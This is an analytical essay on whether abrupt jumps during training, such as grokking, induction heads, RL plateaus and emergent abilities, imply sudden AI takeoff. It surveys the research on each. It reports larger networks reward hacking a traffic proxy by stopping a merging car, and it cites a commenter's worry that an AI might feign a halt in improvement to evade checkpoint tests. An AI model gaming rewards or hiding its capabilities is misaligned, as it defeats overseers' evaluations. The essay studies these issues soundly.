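In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested language models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They sorted the pairs by whether the crucial phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. Their models had 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters and trained for 2,000 steps.

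For five grammatical rules, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on phrases from its training text before it reached 80% on other phrases. A sixth rule showed no delay. Random divisions of the same sentences seldom produced delays as long, so the delays were related to whether the phrases had appeared in training. But phrases that appear in the training text are probably also more common and easier in general, which could explain the delays, and the random divisions don't rule this out. Whatever the cause, a delay between two groups of sentences is not a sudden change in ability. The study also covers only five individual skills, in small models at the very start of training.

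Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, compared ten snapshots of a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE, on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. They found no moment at which the model grokked as a whole. Its loss levelled off at different times for different groups of training texts, and performance on related test questions rose some time after that. The delay was longer for harder material, and in mathematics and programming the model had to master more training text before its scores improved.

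The sharp rises in this study are partly a product of its method. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the snapshot from which the model always answered them correctly. The graph for each group will therefore tend to jump at that snapshot, even if the model is acquiring the ability gradually, one question at a time. Muckatira and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each snapshot (trained it a little further) before testing it, so some of the changes may come from the fine-tuning. There were also only ten snapshots, so each interval covers about a tenth of the run. The study is stronger evidence for delayed improvement in particular areas than for sudden improvement.

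### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Performance can easily plateau during this stage, because a model that almost never succeeds has very little to learn from.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the probability of solving one problem is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)), and training increases θ at the rate d*p*/dθ. Then *p* grows at the rate *p*²(1 − *p*)². Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 10%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. A model that starts at 10% needs only those 27 units.

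*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun et al., 2025) reports this kind of curve in language models learning families of programming problems they could not solve at first. After a long period with almost no reward, accuracy climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, though each jump was within one family of problems. The researchers had to help the models get past the initial plateau, for example by first giving partial credit.

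A more famous example is the "aha moment" of R1-Zero, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding it mainly for correct answers. Partway through training, the model stopped while solving a math problem, wrote that it was having an aha moment, and went back over its reasoning. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning could lead a model to discover new ways of solving problems.

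Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the pretrained model already produced similar reflective passages before any reinforcement learning. Training may have made such reflection more common, but it did not create it. A single passage also can't show how quickly a habit spread. R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and DeepSeek described the improvement as steady.

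## Is a jump within one training run the same as a jump between AI systems?

A network can improve abruptly during training and still end up no better than the previous network. An argument from grokking to takeoff is therefore open to the objection that it draws a conclusion about how successive systems compare from a fact about how one system learns.

### The objection

We can write *A*(*n*, *t*) for the ability of the *n*th AI system after a fraction *t* of its training. A training curve shows one system's ability as *t* goes from 0 to 1, with *n* fixed. The frontier curve includes only the abilities of finished systems, *A*(1, 1), *A*(2, 1), *A*(3, 1) and so on, so it doesn't show how any system's ability changed during training.

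Suppose ten successive models each score zero for the first half of training and then jump, the first to 50, the second to 51, and so on up to 59. Every run contains a large jump, but the best score so far rises only one point with each new model after the first. Now suppose all ten improve steadily throughout training and the first nine finish with the same scores as before, but the tenth has a better design and finishes at 90. The best score jumps by 32 points, although no training curve contains a jump.

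Every training run starts from random weights, so even an unremarkable model has to go from no ability to its final level during training. Similarly, a car goes from rest to its top speed within a minute or so, but that isn't evidence that top speeds rose quickly over the twentieth century.

### The exchange between Soares and Grace

Soares made a similar distinction in 2018, in remarks his colleague Rob Bensinger published in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. He expected different people to build AI in different ways, with each design following its own fairly regular curve. His key point was not that some AI systems would leap in intelligence as they learned. He thought some of the curves would be very steep early on, as the curve for Google's search quality must have been when the engine went from not working to working a little. Occasionally, a new system might overtake all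 human knowledge in an afternoon, soon after it first worked.

Soares thought the main disagreement was about whether improvement in early advanced AI would come from existing systems moving further up their curves or from new systems starting on much steeper ones. He thought that systems able to rewrite themselves would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but he did not consider this the central issue.

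Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than a previous system. She saw no reason why a jump in training would be important unless it made the new system discontinuously better than the last, and in that case she thought it more relevant to talk about the difference between the systems.

Grace's reply provides a simple test, comparing finished systems. Soares could accept it, since his prediction is also about new systems outclassing old ones. Neither treated a jump in a training curve as important in itself.

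### AlphaZero as a test case

Soares's example was AlphaZero. He said nobody was claiming massive discontinuities in its learning curve. But DeepMind had substantially redesigned AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, rather than just training it slightly more, and the resulting system learned on a steeper curve.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, starting from random play, overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and AlphaGo Lee after eight. The differences between finished systems were much smaller than the gains during training. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat a version of its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40. Against Stockfish it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

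On the Elo scale of playing strength, a player rated *d* points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). By that formula, AlphaZero's results put it about 70 points ahead of AlphaGo Zero and about 100 ahead of Stockfish. The version of AlphaGo Zero in this match had trained for three days, but DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for 100 times as long as AlphaZero. AlphaZero may therefore not have been the strongest Go program even when DeepMind announced it.

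The training time was also short in large part because of the hardware. AlphaZero played its practice games on 5,000 specialised chips, so eight hours of training used 40,000 chip-hours, or more than four and a half years on a single chip. *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, notes that the jump between AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort instead of time.

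AlphaZero may have been more of a leap in versatility, since one algorithm mastered three games. AI Impacts considered this possibility but had not checked whether anyone had previously tried to improve versatility.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found an abrupt change during AlphaZero's training. The study used probes to look for human chess concepts in the network throughout training. Many concepts appeared at about the same early point, when the network's choice of moves also changed rapidly and dramatically. A second training run developed in much the same way. Subtler considerations, such as king safety, became important to the network's evaluation of positions only relatively late. An opponent playing the finished program could not have known that the early burst had happened.

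### Induction heads fail the test

The onset of in-context learning is the clearest abrupt change in language model training, but it accounts for almost none of the difference between one finished model and the next. Olsson and colleagues found that every model they trained with at least two layers went through this change, and all of them ended with about the same in-context learning score. If two successive models both gain 0.4 nats from it early in training, it adds nothing to the gap between them.

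The transition also takes up a smaller share of longer runs. If it still ended at about 5 billion tokens, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be past it after 0.05% of the run.

In Olsson and colleagues' results, two-layer models go through the transition and one-layer models never do, so adding a second layer produces a sudden difference between finished systems. This could have mattered at the frontier if the leading models had once had a single layer, but language models had dozens of layers before anyone described induction heads.

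### When a training jump becomes a frontier jump

For an abrupt change in training to cause a jump at the frontier, four conditions have to hold:

1. The change happens in the training of a leading model, with the data and methods that developers use at that scale.
2. Earlier leading models finished their training without going through it.
3. It raises general ability, and by much more than a new model normally adds.
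4. No intermediate version gets in the way. Developers do not catch the change in a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and stop, and nobody releases a system that is only partway through it.

A transition would have to be very large to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Suppose a general score for leading models rises by ten points a year and a new model appears every six months, so each normally adds five points. If one model also goes through a transition worth 30 points that its predecessor lacked, it finishes 35 points ahead. That is 3.5 years of progress in half a year, or a discontinuity of three years. A ten-year discontinuity would require a transition worth 100 points, as much as 20 ordinary releases.

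Releases make progress smoother because a new system usually replaces one that is only a little worse. AI Impacts uses audio players as an example. A new one can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost, but nearly all of those computers already have a working player.

Checkpoints could help in a similar way. Kulveit suggests testing a model throughout training on tasks that involve deception. If the ability develops over many steps, a version that deceives badly should appear before one that deceives well, and the developers could then slow down or stop. How well this works depends on how often they test. If a transition lasted a day, daily tests would probably catch one intermediate version, and hourly tests about two dozen.

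A commenter on Kulveit's essay described a case where continuity would seem to help little. Someone invents a new learning algorithm, and a single run takes a model from random weights to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. Kulveit answered that developers would still be choosing to continue past human level, and that sensible oversight should make them stop. That answer assumes developers would recognise a dangerous version when they tested it, and another commenter objected that the AI might pretend to have stopped improving.

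### What small experiments can show

Experiments on small networks are most useful for the condition about scale. Researchers can use them to find out why an ability forms abruptly, then look for the same cause in larger models. For example, the finding that interdependent parts form together is a reason to expect some abrupt changes at any size. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports similar surges in models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, including on a task that required code to simulate bouncing balls. These models are far larger than those that grok arithmetic but smaller than frontier models.

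Comparing small networks of several sizes can also help explain why an earlier model might lack an ability. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) compared small transformers that had to recall and continue a sequence. Larger networks learned to do this after fewer training examples, but networks of every size made one of the main transitions at nearly the same loss. In such cases, a smaller model may also acquire the ability if it trains for longer, so the larger model's lead need not last.

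Sudden transitions in small networks provide very little evidence about general ability, because each network learns only one narrow task. They also cannot show whether a company would test its checkpoints or release a weaker version first.

Studies of small networks can also only find transitions that small networks can go through. If the same transition occurs in ordinary language-model training, leading models have almost certainly gone through it already, as they have with the formation of induction heads. The transitions observed in small networks are therefore unlikely to be the one that causes a takeoff. At most, they are evidence that similar transitions exist that only larger or differently designed systems can reach.

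*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, that switched from producing fragments to producing coherent words. The change was visible on a linear axis, and the paper presents this as further evidence that emergent behaviour is intrinsic to neural network training. The result is useful evidence that not every such jump is created by a logarithmic axis. But all competent language models learn to spell, so a jump in spelling during training gives no reason to expect one finished model to leap ahead of another.

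### Where the distinction weakens

In three kinds of case, an abrupt change during training could matter directly at the frontier.

Some systems act in the world while they are still learning. AlphaGo Zero used a new version of its network to generate practice games only after that version had beaten the previous best by a set margin. Silver and colleagues removed this step from AlphaZero, which always played with its latest weights. This change affected only practice games. But if a system with internet access learned the same way, any sudden gain would affect its behaviour at the next step, before anyone had a finished model to evaluate. The training curve would then be the relevant one. A system that rewrote its own code would be a more extreme example, which may be why Soares made an exception for it.

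Jumps within a training run are most likely during reinforcement learning, where progress often plateaus and then rises suddenly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this pattern mathematically for tasks that require different numbers of steps. A model masters the shorter tasks first, and continued practice on them improves internal features that it needs for longer ones. Success on the longer tasks stays near zero until the model can complete them reliably enough to learn from its rewards, and then rises quickly. When training includes tasks of many lengths, the theory predicts a series of jumps rather than a single jump to mastery of them all.

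The distinction also weakens if there is a long gap between one system and the next, because a single run can then produce a large gain in capability. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes an extreme version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a new design that works more like the human brain will. He thinks getting from the first impressive version of that design to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research. He does not rule out a single training run being the first to pass both points, perhaps within the same week, with no product released in between.

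Byrnes's scenario would produce a jump between AI systems even if the training curve were smooth, because no earlier system of the same kind would have worked well. His evidence is that the human brain exists and that nobody yet knows how it works, so grokking neither supports nor undermines his case. One objection is that a worse version of the new design should come first. Byrnes answers that something would then have to hold the design back at that level for a long time, and he cannot see what would.

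The size of such a system's leap also depends on how capable other AI systems are when it arrives. Byrnes expects language models to be better, cheaper and far more widespread by then, so the new design would have to surpass stronger models than those of 2025.

Finally, models below a certain size may be unable to make some transitions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tests, models of different sizes all scored at chance until their loss fell to about the same level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports a similar pattern in checkpoints of three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. When loss determines ability in this way, training longer and building a larger model can both lower loss to the threshold.

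Suppose that all models train on the same amount of text and finish with a loss of 3*N*^(−0.1), where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. An ability starts to appear at a loss of 2.2 and is complete at 2.1. A model needs about 22 billion parameters to finish at 2.2 and about 35 billion to finish at 2.1. If developers go straight from 10 billion parameters to 100 billion, the old model has none of the ability and the new one acquires all of it partway through training. If each model is instead 20% larger than the last, the ability arrives over two or three releases.

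This is the best reply to the objection that comparing the two kinds of jump is a category error, because here the jump in training is also why one finished system beats another. But that does not make the jump general. Du and colleagues found that scores on other tests improved smoothly from the start, and that scores on tests with a loss threshold rose gradually once the loss fell below it.

In *takes on takeoff*, the AI researcher Leo Gao includes a more general version among several possible sources of discontinuity. In this scenario, a network groks at some scale without any change in technique, and its internal structure and the way it generalises change so much that earlier trends break. Gao worries mainly that safety methods developed on smaller models would then stop working. He offers this as a possibility, without evidence that it will happen. If scale alone were enough to cause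 it, rival developers with similar resources might reach it at about the same time, which would make it less likely that any one of them gains a lasting lead.

### Category error or missing premise?

The argument is better described as missing a premise than as making a category error, because events in a training run could explain a difference between finished systems. Every frontier model comes from a training run, and the loss-threshold example shows how a transition in that run could put the model ahead of its predecessor.

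The argument by analogy includes no reason to think that the four conditions will all hold at once. The argument from mechanism requires somewhat less. If a planning circuit formed in a system that could already act outside its training environment, the system could do harm before the run ended, even if the finished model would not have set a record. But the circuit would still have to bring a large gain in general ability that earlier systems lacked. Comparisons between finished models of different sizes can provide evidence of such a gain, but a network learning modular arithmetic cannot.

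## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Developers usually train each frontier model with more computation than the last, so an ability that appears abruptly as models grow could be absent from one release and strong in the next.

### The early examples

The best-known early case is translation by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In the 2022 argument from unpredictability, the rise in its translation score from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters counts as a sharp transition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes its translation results as a "smooth trend of improvement" with size.

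How sudden the improvement looks depends heavily on the prompt. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) gives scores for five models in the GPT-3 family. The researchers first asked each model to translate without examples, then added a few of the model's own translations to the prompt as examples, so it received no outside help.

| Model | English to French, no examples | English to French, own examples | French to English, no examples | French to English, own examples |
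|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Large | 1.9 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 21.8 |
| XL | 2.8 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 24.0 |
| Full GPT-3 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 31.8 |

The XL model already scores 14.3 on translation into French when the prompt includes examples, so the smaller models could translate much better than their scores without examples suggest. Without examples, the ability seems to appear suddenly in the full model, but that model has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the XL model, and the table includes no models between those sizes.

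Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such cases their usual name. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they listed dozens. Some examples show the range:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
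| Doing better on maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering exam questions on 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the last of these, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later succeeded with 540 billion parameters.

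The PaLM family, however, had only three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise. Training the largest model took nearly ten times as much computation as training the middle one. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a developer would need more than a year to make that increase.

Wei and colleagues also stress that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design.

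### Reward hacking in larger networks

A larger network can also start to behave in new, unwanted ways. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small networks by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They rewarded each network for a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what they wanted, and varied the networks' size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

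In one traffic task, the network controlled a car joining a highway. It was trained to maximise average speed, as a proxy for the true goal of a short average commute. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if nobody merges, and all 21 travel at 27 if the car joins them. Stopping the car then raises the average speed of all 21 cars from 27 to 28.6, but its passengers never finish their commute.

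Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies. With five of them, more capable networks did worse at the true goal, and in four of those, the true reward fell sharply at a particular network size. Three of the four were traffic tasks. The proxy score rose rapidly at the same point, so a developer who tracked only that score would have thought the larger network was much better.

This is good evidence that tests on smaller systems can miss a failure that appears in larger ones. It is much weaker evidence for a sudden jump in capability, because each of these networks did one narrow task and the larger ones were only better at exploiting that task's scoring rule.

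### Does all-or-nothing scoring create the jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task is *L*, and that *L* falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is *p* = e^(−*L*). If an answer has *k* tokens, and errors on them are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is *p*^*k*. For an answer of ten tokens:

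| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first improvement, from 0.5 to 0.8, removes three of the five errors but barely raises the score for whole answers. The next improvements remove fewer errors but raise that score much more. A short test makes the early progress even harder to see, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right would score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests.

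Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on arithmetic. They asked models in the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to get four- or five-digit answers right seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and performance improved steadily with size. Using many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got answers exactly right more often than they would by chance.

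Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that hundreds of researchers assembled. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods produced an apparent jump. Over 92% of the jumps in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand involved either requiring an exact match or marking a multiple-choice answer right only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump on some tasks under multiple-choice marking, but those jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities.

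Finally, the researchers created apparent jumps on purpose. Small image networks improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures as they grew. When the researchers instead counted how many pictures a network reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size.

Their screening of BIG-Bench could miss large jumps. They divided the range of a model family's scores by a typical difference between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared difference). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for a jump even though the last model is far ahead of the others.

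All-or-nothing scoring can hide the early part of an improvement, but it can't by itself turn a slow improvement into a fast one. In the table, the loss per token must fall from 0.22 to 0.01, a factor of 22, for the share of correct answers to rise from 11% to 90%. Longer answers don't reduce this factor, so if the loss follows a power law, they shift the curve towards larger models without making it any steeper on a logarithmic axis. When accuracy rises this much between two neighbouring models, the loss on that task must have fallen far more quickly than overall loss normally does.

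### Whole answers matter

The most common reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 does little to measure whether the model can add. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model.

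Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from near zero to near one over a short period. Barak adds that many real tasks need a long series of correct steps, and that researchers often can't identify those steps until somebody has solved the task. Until then, they may have no smoothly improving measure to watch.

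This reply is right about the effects of AI, since a program that is 95% correct may be useless while a fully correct one may be very valuable. But the underlying skill can still improve gradually, so the reply gives no reason to think that a larger model works in a fundamentally different way. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the mirage paper, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, objected in the same article that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when.

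Wei also responds to the objection that logarithmic axes create the jumps. The rise in GPT-3's arithmetic performance between about 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis. A logarithmic axis also suits the way developers work, since they usually make each new model several times larger than the last.

### Thresholds under continuous scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers use scores that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues anticipated the metric objection in 2022 and found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were flat. On one of these tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, Wei notes that the loss itself has a large kink that would have been hard to predict.

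The most systematic evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Four of the tests had a loss threshold of about 2.2, above which models of every size scored at chance. These four covered only two kinds of test, each in both languages: school and professional exams, and maths word problems.

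Du and colleagues repeated the exam analysis using the probability a model gave the correct option, and again using the Brier score. Both measures showed a threshold at about the same loss.

The Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 100% averages 1.5. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score fall before the threshold, but no model did better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve like the one for LaMDA is not enough to show that knowledge of the answers was growing smoothly.

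*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* also reports that thresholds remain on MMLU and a test of common sense when researchers score the model's probabilities. The evidence that some thresholds do not depend on the metric is therefore fairly strong. But scores climb only gradually after a threshold, and a model just past it is barely better than chance, so a threshold is not a leap in ability. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may have no further thresholds of this kind.

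### Luck between training runs

Most published curves have one model at each size, so it's hard to tell the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. One task was to add 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits.

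At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the average over all runs rose much more evenly. The share of runs that got at least 20% of answers right did too, with one exception.

Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and that a model scores 90 if it learns the skill and zero if it doesn't. Averaged over many runs, the scores are 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81, which rise in a straight line. But a researcher who trains one model of each size might get 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90, and report that the skill emerges at the fourth size. Another might get 0, 90, 0, 90 and 90. Wei considers curves that fall before they rise especially convincing examples of emergence, but Zhao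 and colleagues found a task where the average fell with size over some range only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept getting better.

The two clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The advocates of emergence are therefore right that an individual model either has the skill or lacks it. The skeptics are right that something changes gradually with size, but it is a model's chance of learning the skill rather than how skilled each model is.

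Learning to add longer numbers also required a minimum network size. Networks with one layer never learned it, however wide the researchers made them, and successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task for which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty, and presents it as a counterexample to the idea that emergence is a mirage. In the addition experiments, though, the minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with one run per size would have put the threshold much too high.

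Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models. Training these from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news articles mixed with exam questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was exam questions, the 500-million-parameter models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not give valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at or somewhat above chance, which is 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better.

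The split thus mainly reflected whether models had learned the test's format. Zhao and colleagues think the format also causes the jumps others have reported on MMLU. If so, one of the most cited examples of emergence is weak evidence of when models acquired the knowledge MMLU is meant to measure.

Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with ten versions of each Pythia model fit this account, since larger models learned a given skill earlier and more reliably. They attribute the larger models' advantage to attention. In their synthetic tasks, adding attention heads made it easier for a model to find the right connections between tokens, while making each head bigger soon stopped helping.

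Chance could therefore put one frontier model ahead of its predecessor in some skill, but is unlikely to put it ahead in every skill. Zhao and colleagues found that the overall training losses of their 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, so the runs that had learned the skill were not a separate group of generally better models.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Even a steep rise in an ability need not be a surprise if researchers can forecast it from smaller models. Soon after GPT-4's release, Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict scores on all-or-nothing tests. He thought researchers could not usefully predict some abilities even from models with half the computation.

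One approach is to fine-tune small models on the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* found that this makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. The researchers fitted the formula

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, α and *C* are constants. To predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning, they set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

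Researchers predicted the thresholds on four tests to within 0.1 nats using only models with 3 billion parameters, almost all of which scored near chance. They then discarded their most advanced models to see how early they could have made the prediction. The earliest successful forecasts used models with 1.9 to 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. With computation growing fivefold a year, this gives five to eleven months of warning.

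Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a difficult programming test. The researchers also made a forecast, which nobody could check at the time, that a model trained on the same data would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

Other researchers have tried to forecast scores directly:

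- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in training computation, if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. This is the pattern that the formula for whole answers implies, since −ln(*p*^*k*) = *kL*.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict how a model's scores will develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. But it needs the early part of a model's accuracy curve, so it is a way to extend a curve that has already begun.

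These successes may not be typical. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolated reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse.

The biggest recent advance is a way to get useful scores from models that fail a test completely. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give a model part of the solution and measure how its score rises with the size of the hint. The hint might be the first 40% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In another version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

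They found that a bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model. In its simplest form, their formula for accuracy is

1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃,

where *C* is the logarithm (base 10) of training computation, *H* is the size of the hint and the β's are constants. Suppose β₁ is 2, β₂ is 8 and a small model has *z* = −6 without a hint. It gets about 0.2% of answers right, which a test could easily miss. With a hint of 0.5, *z* rises to −2 and the score to 12%. Since β₂ × 0.5 equals β₁ × 2, the formula predicts that a model with 100 times the computation would score 12% with no hint at all.

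van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a family of models whose scores without hints stayed near zero over most of the range. From models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23, which was 25.9%, to within three percentage points. A standard scaling law missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when it could use models trained with up to 10^22. Over several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

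Forecasts this good would give developers ample notice, because a thousandfold increase in computation takes more than four years at the current rate of growth. They also weaken the argument that flat scores on a test can't be used to predict what larger models will do. However, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the scores of models that already existed. Their hints also require worked solutions, which they had to generate themselves for two of the three tests. Finally, they left out of their main results any test that every model in a family failed, which is the situation a forecaster faces when an ability is entirely new.

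Computation also determines less of a model's final performance than it used to. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar amounts of pretraining can score very differently because of what developers do to them afterwards. It therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining, rather than a single expected score. All of these methods also depend on having a test, so they can help predict when a model will pass an exam or write a working program, but not when it will acquire a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

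## Why can many small jumps add up to a smooth curve?

A large model's overall loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities change abruptly, if the model learns many things at different times. Neel Nanda, whose study of modular addition appears above, speculated in 2022 that this happens. He expected a circuit to form abruptly whenever its parts depend on one another. A large model contains many circuits that differ in complexity and usefulness, so they would form at different times, and the loss curve would be the sum of many tiny phase changes. His evidence came from toy tasks, including one in which a small network learned ten rules and went through a separate phase change for each.

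A commenter on the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano made a similar point about AI research as a whole. The commenter wrote that progress on a single task often comes in sharp jumps but looks steady on a graph covering many years, and steadier still when the graph combines thousands of tasks.

Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally useful skills, each in an instant and at an independent, random time in a training run. In any 1% of the run, it learns about 10 skills, give or take 3. With 100,000 skills, it learns about 1,000 in the same period, give or take 31. The typical fluctuation falls from about 30% of the average to 3%, even though the model still learns each skill in a single jump.

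Real skills are not equally useful, so a few important ones could still produce visible steps. How visible the steps are depends on how quickly usefulness declines from the most important skill to the least.

### The quantization model

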